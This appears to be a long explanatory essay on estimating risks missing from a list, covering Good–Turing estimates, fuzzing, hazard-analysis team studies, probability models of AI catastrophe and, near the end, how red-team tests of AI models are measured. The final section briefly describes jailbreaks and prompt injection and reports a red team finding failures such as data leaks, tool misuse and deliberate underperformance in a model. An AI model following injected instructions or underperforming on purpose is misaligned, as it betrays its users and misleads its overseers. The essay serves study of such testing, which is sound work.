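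How often a team finds new flaws can reveal more about its system than the fact that its list is unfinished. A team that finds a new serious flaw every hour has more reason to worry, while a team that has found nothing new for a year has some reason to relax. Statisticians have a way to quantify this.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

During the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good tried to break the German navy's Enigma messages. For each message, an operator picked a group of three letters from a book as part of the key. Operators picked some groups much more often than others. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the next message would use a group the codebreakers hadn't seen before. That probability is the missing mass, the total probability of all outcomes that have not yet appeared in a sample.

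The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is f₁/n, where n is the sample size and f₁ is the number of types that appear in the sample exactly once. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* tests it on a simplified simulation of the Enigma problem. After 2,000 messages, the simulated codebreakers had seen 1,009 different groups, 802 of them only once. The estimate is therefore 802/2,000, or 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a group that hadn't appeared in the first 2,000.

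A sample can give information about things that aren't in it. If someone had seen all but one of the 2,000 messages, the remaining message's group would be new to them if no other message used that group. This is true of 802 of the messages. If the next message comes from the same source in the same way, its group should be new about as often, or roughly 40% of the time.

There were 17,576 possible groups, and the codebreakers' list was missing about 94% of them. But the 6% they had seen accounted for roughly 60% of messages, because the common groups turn up early. The number of missing entries was therefore a poor measure of how useful the list was.

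The estimate has a known margin of error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the method to study factual errors by AI models, states a guarantee proved by McAllester and Ortiz. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is within

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n)

of the true missing mass, provided that the samples are independent and come from the same distribution. For 2,000 messages and 95% confidence, the margin is about 11 percentage points. The guarantee in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) is fine for codebreaking but weak for very small risks. To get the margin down to one in a million, we would need about 26 trillion samples. The estimate is often much closer than the guarantee promises, but someone who has to defend a claim of extreme safety can't rely on that.

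### Residual risk in software testing

Ecologists use the same method to estimate the probability that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing, a kind of automated testing in which a program called a fuzzer feeds software huge numbers of partly random inputs. An input's "species" can be the path it takes through the code.

Böhme uses the missing mass as an upper bound on residual risk, which in software testing means the probability that the next test reveals a new bug. Suppose no input has crashed the program so far. Böhme counts crashing and non-crashing inputs on the same path as different species, so every crashing species is still unseen. The probability that the next input causes a crash therefore can't be higher than the probability that it belongs to a new species, which is the missing mass. The tester can estimate the missing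 mass without knowing what any of the bugs are.

In Böhme's main example, a fuzzer called AFL tested a library that opens image files. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths had come up exactly once. That gives an estimate of 447/63,600,000, or about 7 in a million per input. After 24 hours it had tried 124.8 million inputs and only 95 paths had come up exactly once, which cuts the estimate to about 0.8 in a million. New paths had become much rarer, but a tester who went by the time since the last one would have thought they were becoming more common, because that time had fallen from 18 minutes to 31 seconds.

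So even with an incomplete list, a tester can put an upper limit on the danger from unlisted routes. The limit covers only inputs that this fuzzer can produce, and it holds only if the testing tools recognise failures when they happen and the probabilities stay roughly the same during testing. Böhme illustrates the restriction on inputs with a net that can't catch animals smaller than its mesh.

Good–Turing can also greatly overestimate the risk. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, point out that testers often count pieces of code instead of whole paths, and one run can reach many new pieces. Dividing the number of pieces seen once by the number of runs then gives the expected number of new pieces per run, which isn't a probability because it can be greater than one.

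They illustrate this with an imaginary program that has a rarely used branch about a thousand pieces long. After 99 runs, four pieces have come up exactly once, so the estimate is 4/99, or about 0.04. The hundredth run enters the long branch, which raises the number of pieces seen exactly once to 1,021. The estimate is then 1,021/100, or 10.21, which is a "probability" of 1,021%.

Lee and Böhme correct the estimate by counting the *runs* that contain at least one piece seen only once, then dividing by the total number of runs. In the example, three of the 100 runs contain such a piece, so the estimate is 0.03. They tested the correction on eight real programs, where its median error was a fifth of the original method's. The difference was largest for SQLite, a widely used database. Its true chance of reaching new code fell to one in a thousand after about 6 minutes of testing. The corrected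 estimate fell to that level after 7 minutes, and the original after almost 6 hours.

The corrected figure is still an upper bound on the risk. When Lee and Böhme compared it with the actual rate of new bugs in four programs, its average error was 38 to 348 times the true risk, because most new code doesn't contain a bug. (The original method's average error was 124 to 3,558 times the true risk.) An unlisted route may not lead to harm, so even a good estimate of how much is missing from a list overstates how much *harm* is missing.

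*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good–Turing to machine-learning systems that are about to be deployed. It covers situations that came up too few times in the data to be relied on, as well as those that never came up.

### What a clean record shows

A simpler rule applies when a system has passed every test. If each test fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)^n. This chance is below 5% when p exceeds about 3/n, so after n tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. For example, if 300 parachutes chosen at random all open, the failure rate is probably below 1%.

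Using this rule doesn't require a list of the ways a parachute can fail. The limit covers torn fabric, tangled lines and causes that no engineer has thought of, because any of them would have stopped some parachutes from opening. But the tests have to resemble real use. If all 300 drops took place in dry weather, the result doesn't cover a parachute that freezes shut.

Drug regulators require companies to use the same calculation when a side effect didn't appear in any trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. It can make side effects look more common than they are, since 3/n is the highest rate that fits the evidence reasonably well. Someone who tests a system 30 times without a failure gets an upper limit of 10%, but reporting this as a 10% risk would be a mistake. The step in the listing argument from "nobody has ruled out a high risk"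 to "the risk is high" is a similar mistake.

For the image library, the rule gives a limit of about one crash in 21 million inputs after the first 12 hours, if we treat the inputs as independent. This is far below the Good–Turing figure of 7 in a million because it counts only crashes, while Good–Turing counts anything new. The 3/n rule is therefore better for estimating how often the program will crash, and Good–Turing is more useful for deciding whether more testing is likely to find anything new.

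Showing that a risk is very small takes many tests. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion uses, testers need three billion tests without a failure. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, nobody can run those tests in the real world, and a simulation may leave out whatever would cause the failure.

### Why a searcher breaks these estimates

These figures describe the risk from one more input of the kind the tester used, but an attacker may try many more. If each random input has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a route, a tester who makes 10,000 tries has a 37% chance of missing it, while an attacker who makes 100,000 tries has a 99.995% chance of finding it.

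To be 95% confident that an attacker with 100,000 random tries has less than a 1% chance of success, a tester must show that the failure rate is below about one in ten million. That takes 30 million tests without a failure, or 300 times as many as the attacker's tries. Defenders can sometimes run that many, since they can test around the clock on their own machines. But an ordinary clean record, with about as many tests as the attacker has tries, is weak evidence of safety.

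The attacker may also learn from each try. Many modern fuzzers do this by keeping any input that reaches new code and making small changes to it, so the probability of hitting a given bug rises during the search. Böhme (2018) found that this had little effect on the accuracy of the estimates in long campaigns. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that methods designed for unguided testing substantially underestimate the risk in guided testing. An engineer who trusted them might stop while the real risk was still far above the target, and reaching the target could take a campaign many times longer.

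When Lee and Böhme tried their two remedies on eight programs, one underestimated the chance of finding something new by a factor of about 2,600 on average, and the other overestimated it by a factor of about 70, or 33 with the corrected way of counting. Statisticians can record every step a fuzzer takes and still get estimates this inaccurate, so we shouldn't expect a precise figure for a human attacker, let alone for an AI system that chooses its own methods.

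Worse, an attacker may not sample inputs the way the tester did. OSS-Fuzz, a free service, continuously fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects, including GStreamer, which plays audio and video on many Linux computers. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer in December 2024, after it had been in the service for seven years. The fuzzers had reached only about 19% of its code, and more tests with them would not have found bugs in the code they weren't reaching. Other bugs survive because they need an input of more than two gigabytes, while fuzzers usually stop at about one megabyte. Some take hours to trigger, and fuzzers give each input only a few thousandths of a second.

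Running all the code in tests isn't enough either. GitHub gives the example of a small web server in which one function ran 1,910 times during testing without a problem. The function divides by a number that becomes zero if a visitor asks for exactly 4,312 bytes of padding. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate is probably below 0.16% per request. For random requests it is much lower, since a random 32-bit padding size would be 4,312 about once in 4.3 billion tries. But an attacker who reads the code can crash the server on the first attempt.

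Both figures are correct. The probability of an unlisted route depends on both the system and whatever chooses the inputs, so a figure from ordinary use is a poor guide to the probability under attack. This is the best support probability theory offers for the listing argument, but it works only if we also assume a capable searcher with a motive.

People also make the reverse mistake of judging how likely a failure is from one successful attack. The attack shows that a route exists, but *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that finding one input that makes a language model fail doesn't show how often the model fails in its normal output. Estimating that frequency takes separate methods.

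### Any failure, or every failure

Nobody can sample the outcomes of building superintelligence, so people who want to estimate the probability of extinction usually break the question into parts and multiply their probabilities. The answer depends heavily on how they combine the parts.

Soares, who has put the chance of ruin from AI in our lifetimes above 90%, describes a rough model in which many things have to go right for humanity to survive. A leading organisation needs enough time to build a safe system and a plan for using it. Researchers have to foresee and solve every lethal problem, partly without an advanced AI to study. The organisation also has to notice warning signs, tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure and keep the technology from leaking. Failure at any one of these can be enough for ruin. Soares doesn't give a number for each, but if there were ten independent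 requirements and humanity had an 80% chance of meeting each, its chance of meeting all ten would be about 11%.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite end. They describe four barriers, any one of which would save humanity:

- *Technical plateau*: the science proves too hard, so nobody builds an extremely powerful AI.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research.
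- *Alignment*: powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us.
- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying us.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four barriers fail. The probability of that is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. The philosophers calculate this probability for several imaginary people. The middle columns below show how likely each person thinks each barrier is to hold if the earlier ones have failed.

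| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

These figures cover a few thousand years, and "destroyed" includes a drastic fall in population or the loss of human autonomy, so we can't compare them directly with Soares's figure. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5% or so. Someone who gives the two plateaus an 80% chance of saving us would have to give alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance of saving us if the plateaus fail, to keep the risk below 5%.

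They also make two slips. For a person who gives every barrier a 5% to 25% chance of holding, they put the risk between roughly 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%. They also write that the strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times more likely than the pessimist does, but that is the ratio between the two chances of destruction. The chances of survival, 99.99% and 34.39%, differ by a factor of about three.

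These details matter less than whether humanity needs several things to all go well or only one of them. Suppose four things each have an independent 50% chance of going well. If all four must go well for humanity to survive, as in Soares's model, the chance of ruin is 93.75%. If one is enough, as in the survival stories, the chance of ruin is 6.25%. So two people could agree on every probability and still be on opposite sides of the debate.

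Both arrangements could be partly right. Most of Soares's requirements concern building an aligned AI and using it well, so we could treat them as conditions for the alignment barrier to hold. If that barrier requires four conditions, each with a 50% chance of being met, and each of the other three barriers has a 50% chance of holding, the risk of destruction is about 12%. Soares would object that the other barriers are much less than 50% likely to hold, and this calculation can't show whether he is right. A critic of his model objects that it assumes, without stating it as a premise, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity.

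### When barriers fail together

Figures that assume the barriers are independent can be badly wrong if the barriers share a weakness. Suppose each of four barriers fails 10% of the time. If they are independent, all four fail together once in 10,000 times. Now suppose half of each barrier's failures have a common cause, such as a race between countries that makes everyone careless, which occurs 5% of the time and breaks all four barriers at once. Each barrier still fails 10% of the time, but the chance that all four fail together is now just over 5%, about 500 times higher than if they were independent.

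The method of Cappelen and colleagues allows for this, because it asks how likely each barrier is to fail *given* that the earlier ones have. These probabilities are hard to estimate honestly. In the example with the common cause, a barrier that fails 10% of the time overall fails 99.7% of the time when the other three have failed, because their failure strongly suggests that the common cause is present. The strong optimist in the table has to believe that oversight would still work 90% of the time after science, politics and alignment had all failed. Believing that each barrier is 90% reliable on its own doesn't justify a 0.01% chance that all four fail.

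In Soares's model, dependence between the requirements makes survival more likely. If humanity either meets all ten requirements or fails all ten, depending on how competent it is, an 80% chance of meeting each gives an 80% chance of survival, instead of the 11% it would give if the requirements were independent. Soares accepts that his requirements are linked in this way. He says listing more problems can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. But he thinks he is unlikely to be wrong about that, and cites the response to COVID-19 as evidence.

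If the four things are completely dependent, they either all go well or all go badly. Each has a 50% chance, so the risk is 50% in both arrangements. For anyone who suspects that one underlying factor decides most of the outcome, studying that factor is more useful than adding items to either list.

### A probability for "everything else"

Both kinds of model can leave something out. Soares may have missed a requirement, and Cappelen and colleagues mention that one could add an entry for "other survival stories". They discuss some odd candidates, such as rescue by aliens, humans merging with AI, or hostile AI systems keeping each other in check. If other survival stories had a 20% chance of saving us after all four barriers failed, the moderate optimist's risk would fall from 6.25% to 5%.

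A catch-all entry covers whatever routes nobody has thought of. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against giving a probability of zero to anything logically possible, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can then change it. He wanted to leave a little probability even for the moon being made of green cheese. So the catch-all should get a probability above zero, but both one in a million and 50% would satisfy Lindley's advice.

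In his work on scientific inference around 1970, the physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony included a catch-all hypothesis to cover unformulated theories, because scientists can never be sure that the true theory is among those they have formulated. He preferred not to give the catch-all a definite probability, partly because using Bayes' rule requires knowing how strongly each hypothesis predicts the evidence, and nobody can work out what an unformulated hypothesis predicts.

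The resulting uncertainty can be large. Suppose we give the catch-all a 20% probability, then see an event that had a 50% chance of happening if one of the listed hypotheses was true. The catch-all's probability should now be anywhere from 0% to 33%, depending on how well the unknown hypotheses predict the event. If the listed hypotheses gave the event only a 1% chance, the upper limit is 96%. A big surprise can therefore be a good reason to take the catch-all much more seriously, though we don't have to.

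Someone who doesn't assign a probability to the catch-all can still compare the entries on the list. They can say, for instance, that a cyberattack is twice as likely as an engineered pandemic, or how likely each is if the true answer is on the list. But they can't give a total probability of harm, so they can't conclude that harm is likely because so much is missing from the list, or that it is unlikely because everything on the list is unlikely.

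The philosopher Kyle Stanford gives a reason to think the catch-all is often large. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted their evidence about as well as the theories they accepted, and that later scientists accepted some of these alternatives. Much of his evidence comes from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. He concludes that today's scientists are probably missing good alternatives to their fundamental theories too.

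If Stanford is right about science, we should hesitate to trust any list of what a new kind of mind could do. But the unconceived possibilities include harmless outcomes too, so we can't infer a large risk from a large catch-all probability without a reason to think that most of that probability belongs to harmful outcomes.

When someone thinks of a new possibility, a simple way to adjust the probabilities is to take the new entry's share out of the catch-all and leave the rest alone. If the catch-all had 10% and the new route deserves 4%, the catch-all keeps 6%. Under a more general rule, which philosophers and economists call reverse Bayesianism, the old possibilities should keep the same probabilities relative to each other.

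Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, who study how people should reason as they become aware of new possibilities, argue that this rule is wrong in general. In one of their examples, someone is wondering whether the film at a local cinema will be a thriller or a comedy, and whether it will be in French or German. It then occurs to them that the difficulty of the language matters too. They think the cinema's owner would choose a film with simple language, and they associate simple language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely relative to a comedy than it did before. A defender of the rule could reply that the filmgoer did two things, noticing a new possibility and then using what they knew about the owner, but the ratio still changed.

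New routes to harm can have the same effect. If a security team discovers that an attacker could read passwords from a computer's memory, every other attack that needs a password becomes more likely too. The discovery is also evidence about how complete the team's list was. If the team had thought the list almost complete, it may have to raise the probability of the catch-all, even though one route has just been moved out of it. Good–Turing behaves the same way, because a type that appears for the first time adds one to the number of types seen once.

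An estimate for the catch-all is easiest to defend when it comes from a record of past accidents. Suppose that in some industry, engineers had listed the causes of 60% of past accidents beforehand. If the listed causes of a new system add up to a 0.3% risk, a reasonable first estimate of the total is 0.5%. This assumes that the new system resembles the old ones and that its engineers list causes about as well as their predecessors did. Without such a record, someone has to estimate the catch-all by judgement, and in experiments, people tend to set it too low.

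## Experiments on people who list what can go wrong

In the best-known experiment on this, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree for a car that won't start (*Fault Trees*, 1978, reprinted 2012). A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a catch-all called "all other problems". Some people saw a shorter tree, with three of the six named branches missing.

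Every participant estimated how many of every 100 delays each branch would cause. The instructions warned that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. If people who saw a short tree had noticed what was missing, they should have assigned as many delays to the catch-all as people who saw the full tree assigned to the catch-all and the missing branches combined. The same psychologists give the results in a later chapter, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

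| Group | People | Missing branches | Share given to "all other problems" | Share that would match the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 93 | None | 7.8% | |
| Students | 29 | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | 26 | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | 13 | None | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | 16 | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

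The students with the first short tree should have made the catch-all six times as large, but they didn't double it. They gave most of the missing share to the branches they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43% and the fuel system's from 19% to 31%.

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into the catch-all, while students with the same tree moved 16%. But there were very few mechanics, and they still left out more than half of what they should have moved.

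A second study gave the same result, and people who saw a short tree also thought the car was less likely overall to fail to start. This second finding matters more for safety than the size of the catch-all, because leaving dangers off a list can make the whole system look safer.

The experiment tests whether people's answers are consistent, not whether they are right. The last column of the table comes from other participants' estimates, and nobody counted real breakdowns. The people who saw the full tree may have overestimated the share of breakdowns caused by ignition problems.

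### Why people underrate the catch-all

The participants may have trusted whoever drew the tree. If an expert draws a diagram of why cars don't start, it's reasonable to assume the main causes are on it. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this by giving people cover stories that made the tree more or less credible. They couldn't trace any of the underestimation to credibility.

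They found some support for a second explanation, that the categories are ambiguous. Someone who sees no ignition branch might count a bad spark plug as an engine problem instead of putting it in the catch-all. But the main cause was availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The label "all other problems" doesn't bring a particular fault to mind the way "battery" makes people think of flat batteries.

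In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people with more knowledge of the subject were more accurate, though they still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches. In another of the paper's experiments, people who came up with more reasons for a failure gave a smaller share to the catch-all than people who came up with fewer. Finding many reasons felt harder, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that not much was left. Further experiments suggested that people who know little about a subject rely on this feeling, while people who know more rely on the reasons they have recalled.

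A safety team could make the same mistake at the end of a long brainstorming session. The team may struggle for ideas because few hazards remain, or because its members are tired and have the same background. The Good–Turing estimate avoids this problem because it relies on counts, not on how hard the search felt.

### Why a longer list can make a risk look bigger

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory around effects like this one. According to *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994), people attach probabilities to *descriptions* of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. When someone compares A with an alternative B, the judged probability of A is

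P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

If someone splits A into two parts, A₁ and A₂, the theory says that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

So naming the parts of A can raise its judged probability, even though the event is the same, and naming the parts of B can lower the judged probability of A.

As an invented example, suppose someone's support for "AI causes a catastrophe" is 1 and their support for "it doesn't" is 4. They will put the risk at 20%. A speaker then splits the catastrophe into an engineered pandemic, an attack on the power grid and everything else, and each part gets a support of 0.6. The total is now 1.8, so the judged risk rises to 31%. If another speaker splits "it doesn't" into three parts with a support of 2.4 each, the risk goes back to 20%. The judged risk can therefore go up and down without anyone learning anything new about AI.

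In the car experiment, when students saw the starting system, ignition and mischief as separate branches, they gave those three and the catch-all a total of 46.8%. When the catch-all had to cover all four, they gave it 14.0%. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people thought a branch was more important when it was split into two. But adding detail within the branches had only small effects, so a longer description doesn't always raise the estimate much.

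Tversky and Koehler found that splitting an event has a stronger effect when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. In the car experiment, people estimated frequencies (so many delays out of 100), and the effect was still large. People who discuss extinction from AI nearly always give a probability, so the effect on their estimates may be even larger. None of these experiments used AI scenarios, though, so they don't show how large the effect would be for AI risk.

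The theory implies that the judged probabilities of a claim and its opposite add up to 100%, but this is disputed. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues report experiments in which such pairs add up to more than 100% and others in which they add up to less, and they propose an extension of the theory to account for this. The car results don't depend on this part of the theory.

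Support theory leaves open the more important question of whether the short list or the long one gives the better estimate. Someone who hears ten AI scenarios and raises their estimate may be correcting for dangers they had forgotten, or may be overreacting to the list.

People do exaggerate some dangers. Slovic and colleagues describe studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how often Americans died of 41 causes. The participants thought homicide killed about as many people as strokes, when strokes killed about 11 times as many. Two newspapers had a similar bias, running about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Leading researchers in recombinant DNA, an early form of genetic engineering, told the public about some remote, hypothetical risks and soon regretted it,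 because the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity.

This supports Cowen's worry that people can talk themselves into pessimism. To estimate the risk from AI fairly, people would need to list the ways things could go well in as much detail as the ways they could go badly. Even then, the estimate would depend on which possibilities they happened to think of.

### Two teams, one system

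In the car experiment, the psychologists knew what was missing from the list because they had removed it. A real safety team writes its own list and can't see what it left out, but a second team analysing the same system may find some of the omissions.

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) asked two groups to list what could go wrong at a London service for patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. They met on the same day and used the same diagram of the service's tasks. The first group spent two hours on SWIFT, a structured brainstorm in which participants ask "what if?" at every step, and found 61 risks. The second spent six hours on HFMEA, a method of listing and scoring the ways each step could fail, and found 72.

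Only 17 of the first group's 61 risks had a full match on the second group's list, and another 11 had a partial match. The second group gave 12 of its risks the highest rating and marked them for further analysis. The first group's list had no full match for any of these 12, and not even a partial match for seven, including the risk of recording the wrong dose. Since the groups differed in people, method and time, the study can't show which difference caused the mismatch.

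Potts and colleagues then estimated how many risks there were in total, using a method that biologists use to count animals. A biologist catches some animals, tags them and lets them go, then catches a second batch and sees how many have tags. If half of the second batch have tags, the first batch was probably about half of the population. For two teams that find N₁ and N₂ hazards, with N₁₂ in common, the estimated total is

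N = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂.

Potts and colleagues used a slightly adjusted formula, counted each partial match as half, and estimated a total of about 190 risks. The two lists together contain only about 110 different risks, which would leave about 80 on neither.

Some of what both groups missed was already known. Neither mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the service takes blood samples. Earlier investigations had found that communication with family doctors was a major problem, but both lists largely omitted it. The diagram covered only tasks under the service's direct control, so both groups overlooked the same area.

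The method assumes that the teams work independently and that no hazard is easier to find than another. If both teams find mostly the obvious hazards, their lists will overlap a lot and the estimated total will be too low, so the lists could look nearly complete even if neither team searched thoroughly.

Teams can also do much better than those at the clinic. In *Measuring Hazard Identification*, Caseley, Guerra and Froome compared two contractors competing to supply the UK Ministry of Defence with equipment for a vehicle. Excluding some optional extras that the ministry later dropped, the contractors had listed 45 and 33 hazards halfway through, with 22 in common. The formula gives a total of 67.5, so they had found about 67% and 49% of the hazards. By the end they had listed 40 and 41, with 35 in common. That gives a total of about 47, so each had found more than 85%.

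The contractors employed experienced safety engineers, and each spent about 350 hours setting up its safety analysis. The clinic's staff had never used these methods before and had only a few hours, so their results are a poor guide to what a serious effort can find. Even so, one contractor missed excessive vibration and the other missed inadequate ventilation, both ordinary hazards. Matching the lists also depended partly on judgement, and a different auditor did it each time.

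### What counts as all the hazards

A team's score depends heavily on what its list is compared with. In *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (1985), Suokas used several standards to test methods including HAZOP. In HAZOP, a team works through a plant asking what would happen if something, such as a flow or a temperature, departed from the plan. As Caseley and colleagues summarise it, HAZOP found 89% of the hazards that it was designed to look for and that at least one method in the study had found, and 71% of those that appeared in accident reports.

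Both standards are incomplete, because the first omits any hazard that every method missed and the second omits accidents that haven't happened yet. The tagging formula estimates how many hazards nobody has found, but only on the assumption that they are no harder to find than the others.

Accident records at least come from outside the teams that list the hazards. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 69 incidents, 51 of them from seven Finnish process plants, and judged whether four standard methods would have identified the factors that contributed to them. They concluded that the methods would have found 55% of the factors overall, including 66% of physical factors, 49% of human ones and only 33% of those involving management and information. These judgements may overstate how well the methods work,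 because they were made in hindsight and a cause looks easier to find once it is known.

A test in two English hospitals gave a similar figure. Two teams, working separately, each listed 50 ways the use of two antibiotics could go wrong, but only 17 were on both lists. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, checked the teams' work against three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 (59%) were of a type the teams had listed. Neither team had listed the most commonly reported failure, missed doses, which accounted for seven of the other nine.

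A developer whose safety case claims to cover every hazard should therefore expect critics to ask who else has tried to list the hazards, and how much that list overlapped with the developer's.

### Language models as an extra team

A language model could provide a second list with little effort. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) present free software that uses language models for parts of STPA, a method that looks for hazards in the way a system is controlled. They tested it on real analyses by engineers and researchers and report that the models completed the tasks with high accuracy.

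This is good evidence that language models can save engineers time, but weaker evidence that they can find hazards the engineers missed. If a model's list is graded against the engineers' own analysis, the model gets no credit for those hazards. A better test of completeness would be to give a model the design of a plant that later had accidents and check its list against what happened. The testers would have to make sure the model hadn't read about those accidents in training.

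*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) discusses the idea of a language-model hazard analysis that validates itself. Such checks could catch contradictions and skipped steps, but they are less likely to catch hazards the model missed the first time, since it may miss them again. Two runs of one model may also miss the same hazards, so they aren't independent teams, and a large overlap between their lists wouldn't show that little is missing.

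### How dangerous the missing hazards are

These counts don't measure how dangerous the risks are. Of the 80 or so risks that both groups at the clinic may have missed, several might be able to kill a patient, or most might only lead to lost forms. The codebreakers' list of Enigma groups was very incomplete but still covered most messages, and an incomplete list of hazards may likewise cover most of the harm.

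Some evidence suggests that risk is concentrated in this way. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk-assessment methods for patient safety*, a review of research on surgical patients, describes a study in which staff identified 102 risks. They judged that their top 20 recommendations covered about 75% of the total estimated risk. But that total included only the risks they had identified, so the figure doesn't measure how much risk they missed.

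In the hospital study by Shebl and colleagues, the teams missed the most commonly reported failure, which is stronger evidence against the hope that teams at least catch what matters. They also seem to have overrated the severity of the failures they did list. They mostly scored these five to seven out of ten, while staff who reported similar incidents recorded minor harm or none. The comparison is a bit unfair to the teams, who may have been scoring the worst that could happen, while the reports recorded what did happen.

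The largest comparison had a more reassuring result, at least for the list itself. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, describe a European project in which seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant. The teams' scenarios differed substantially in detail, but all seven identified the most important hazardous events. (An event that all of them missed couldn't have counted as important, of course.)

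The teams then estimated how often certain accidents would happen. For a break or disconnection between a truck and the arm that unloads it, the six teams that gave numbers had estimates ranging from about once in 270 years to about once in 6.7 million years, a factor of about 25,000. Some of the disagreement came from basic assumptions, such as the length of one pipe, for which the teams used values from 10 to 1,000 metres. They agreed much more closely on which accidents were more likely than others.

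All six had the same accident on their lists, so adding more accidents would not have brought their estimates closer together. To agree more closely, they needed better records of how often unloading arms fail.

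## What red-team tests of AI models measure

People who test an AI model can attack it thousands of times and count the failures, whereas nobody can break thousands of unloading arms to find out how often they fail. Red teams used to consist of people, but many now use one language model to write the attacks and another to judge whether they worked.

Two kinds of attack come up most often. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that a model does something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or file, and a model working for somebody else reads and follows them. Some researchers expect that developers will never fully eliminate prompt injection.

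### Four measures and what they divide

Many studies calculate the *attack success rate* as the share of goals achieved, and count a goal as achieved if any attempt at it works. This can be much higher than the share of attempts that work, which is what the name suggests. Suppose a red team has 100 harmful requests and makes 50 attempts at each one. If 200 of the 5,000 attempts work, and those successes come from 60 different requests, the team can report a success rate of 4% per attempt or 60% per request.

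*Category coverage* is the fraction of harm categories on the testers' list in which at least one attack succeeded. *Technique coverage* is the same fraction for known ways of constructing an attack. The *discovery rate* is the number of distinct failures found per unit of time or per attempt.

A red-team test can find many failures but miss whole categories of them. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran an automated red team against GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They looked for six categories of failure, including leaking data, misusing tools and deliberately underperforming. The program found 47 distinct failures, with at least one in every category, while three human experts with the same number of queries found 12 failures in five categories. When the researchers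 dropped the requirement to cover every category, the program still found 44 failures, but in only two categories.

Even full coverage of the six categories gives no information about a seventh. Suppose two models each fail at least once in all six, and nobody has tested either for dangerous medical advice. The first never gives such advice, and the second gives it in half its answers about drug doses. Coverage is 6/6, or 100%, for both. If the red team adds medical advice to the list, coverage drops to 6/7, or 86%, for both, although neither model has changed. Once the team tests for it, coverage returns to 100% for the second model and stays at 86% for the first.

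The example also shows that this kind of coverage goes up when a model fails. A perfectly safe model would score zero, but so would any model whose red team was too weak to find its failures. A high score is therefore evidence of skilled testers and an unsafe model, while a low score is hard to interpret without knowing how good the testers were.

### Instructions decide what a red team looks for

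Red teams need instructions on what to look for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how much those instructions matter. They first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some instructions asked people only to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single area of risk and divided it into subcategories.

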